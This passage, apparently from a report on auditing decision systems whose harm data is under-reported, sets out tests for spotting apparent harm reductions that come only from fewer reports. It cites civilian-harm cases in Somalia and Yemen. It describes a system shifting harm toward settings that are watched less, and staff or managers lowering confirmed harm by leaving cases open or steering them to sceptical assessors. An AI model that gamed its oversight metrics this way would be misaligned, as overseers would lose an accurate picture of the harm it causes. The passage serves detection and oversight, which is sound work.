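The Bogotá studies show how to do the second step. *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) takes each district's reporting rate from a survey by the city's chamber of commerce, then keeps each simulated crime with a probability equal to its district's rate. For harm reports, the rates could come from audits or household surveys.

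The table applies a simple version to the running example, with 1,000 uses of each procedure, no false reports and a single choice at the end. Procedure A is more harmful, so choosing it is a mistake.

| How the system chooses | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| Fewest confirmed harms | 81% |
| Corrected with one reporting rate for both procedures | 81% |
| Corrected with separate rates, each measured on 20 known harmful cases | 7% |
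| Random audit of a tenth of the unresolved cases | 4% |
| Corrected with separate rates that are known exactly | 1% |

A reasonable pass mark is choosing the wrong option at most 5 per cent of the time when the options differ by enough to matter. The audit passes, and the correction based on 20 cases narrowly fails. This mark and those that follow are judgements about acceptable risk, so an organisation whose mistakes can kill people may want stricter ones.

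The organisation should also repeat the test with the least favourable reporting rates that its evidence allows, and require that at most 10 per cent of the system's choices are wrong. The bias in the Baltimore simulations changed over time, so each run should be long, and the system should make no more mistakes in the second half than in the first.

*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates crime policy in Bolivia, has two more features worth copying. It counts true victimisation and formal reports separately, so a policy that increases trust in the police can produce more reports without more crime. It also allows some of the crime that police suppress in one place to reappear in places they target less. A harm simulation needs this second feature to show whether a system is moving its harm to where it isn't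 seen, and even then it can only show reporting faults that its designers included.

### Keeping one source out of training

Once the system is in use, the organisation needs a source of evidence that does not influence the system. Engineers should leave this source out of the training data, and managers should not use it to set thresholds or bonuses. If harm has really fallen, this source should show a fall too.

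The test could require the held-out count to fall by at least half as much, in percentage terms, as the count of confirmed harm used for training. If the training count halves, the held-out count should fall by at least a quarter. With about 40 reports in the held-out source beforehand, a system that had really halved its harm would pass about 94 per cent of the time, and a system that had changed only its reports would pass about 10 per cent of the time. With 160 reports, the chance of wrongly passing the second system falls below 1 per cent.

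To test whether harm has fallen, an organisation needs a source that was held out of training and that misses different harms from those the training data misses. Two groups that rely on the same journalists would both record less harm if the system moved to a district closed to journalists, so hospital records or a household survey would be a better check. Once engineers use a source to correct the system, it is no longer held out, and the organisation needs another.

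The choice of assessors can distort a check even if every assessor is honest. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) took existing judgements by 104 people on whether an AI assistant's responses were safe, and simulated a study in which each person judged three responses. They used people's past judgements to decide who would judge which responses, while keeping each person's workload, the number of judges per response and the balance of genders the same. In one split of the data, a model trained on the results flagged 72 per cent of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16 per cent when assignments ignored past judgements. In another split the figures were 5 per cent and zero, so the size of the effect varies widely.

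A manager who knows which assessors are sceptical about strikes on buildings could reduce confirmed harm by sending them those cases. The organisation should therefore assign a share of cases to assessors at random and compare the findings with those from the other cases. It passes the test if, among cases of the same type, the two groups' rates of confirmed harm differ by no more than chance would explain.

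### Scoring old decisions again

The organisation can also use later findings as a test. It takes decisions several years old, applies the same update rule to their current labels, and counts how many decisions would change. The result can change abruptly. Anyone judging the 2025 Yemen campaign by the public official tally would have found no civilian deaths in July 2026 and 153 a month later.

A reasonable pass mark is that fewer than one decision in ten would change. The direction of the changes also matters. If later labels were equally likely to favour either option, nine or more of ten changed decisions would go the same way only about 2 per cent of the time. A result that lopsided suggests that the early labels are biased, and the organisation should wait longer or correct for the bias before acting on them.

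An organisation that never reopened a case would pass this test, so some of the later labels should come from random audits of old cases, including cleared ones.

### Watching for warning signs

Three measurements can give an earlier warning. The first is the share of unresolved cases, because staff can lower the confirmed harm rate by leaving difficult cases open. Suppose A's confirmed cases fall from 40 to 20 per 1,000 uses while its unresolved cases rise from 160 to 185. If every unresolved case were harmful, the harm rate would have risen from 20 to 20.5 per cent. A passes only if the combined share of confirmed and unresolved cases falls when the organisation compares uses of the same age. Auditors still need to check cleared cases, because staff could also lower the combined share by clearing everything.

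Reports can also fall while audited harm barely changes. Suppose confirmed harm drops from 40 to 20 per 1,000 uses, but true harm, as estimated from random audits, drops only from 100 to 95. The share of harm that is reported and confirmed has then fallen from 40 to 21 per cent, which explains nearly all of the apparent improvement. Harm should count as having fallen only if audited harm drops by more than chance would explain. With 40 unresolved cases audited in each period, that means a drop of about 3 percentage points. A rise in reports should not count as a failure if audited harm is steady, because that would penalise the organisation for making it easier to complain.

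In Somalia, the number of official reports is a poor guide on its own to whether harm has fallen. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, but it had declared a record 104 air strikes in 2026 by the start of December (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). The Guardian found in an investigation that US strikes on Jamaame in November 2025 had killed 12 civilians, eight of them children (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia*). The Department of War accepted no civilian deaths in Somalia in its report on 2025.

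The third measurement is drift towards settings that few people observe. The organisation can multiply the share of uses in each setting by that setting's audited reporting rate and add up the results. In the example of the two districts, this expected reporting rate starts at 40 per cent. After the first quarter's move it is:

0.4 × 76% + 0.6 × 4% = 32.8 per cent

A suitable test would let the value fall by no more than a tenth from its starting level, here to 36 per cent, unless auditors had first checked the new setting. The system would fail this test after one quarter, four quarters before it left the open district completely.

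Settings should include methods and agencies as well as places. Airwars notes that US Africa Command declares almost all of its air strikes in Somalia but rarely reports ground actions, while the CIA neither confirms nor denies its attacks. Moving an operation from air to ground, or from the command to the CIA, could therefore change the official record without changing the harm. A long gap in declared strikes is ambiguous for the same reason. When the command had declared no strike on the Islamic State's Somali branch for six months, New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* asked whether the command's numbers could be trusted.

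If nobody has audited a setting, the organisation can compare its reports with those from similar settings. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) does this for crime records by grouping areas with similar profiles and looking for any that differ from their peers. An organisation can use a difference to decide where to send auditors, but not to determine how much crime is missing from the records, or why. The setting should pass only once the auditors have explained the difference or measured the setting's reporting rate.
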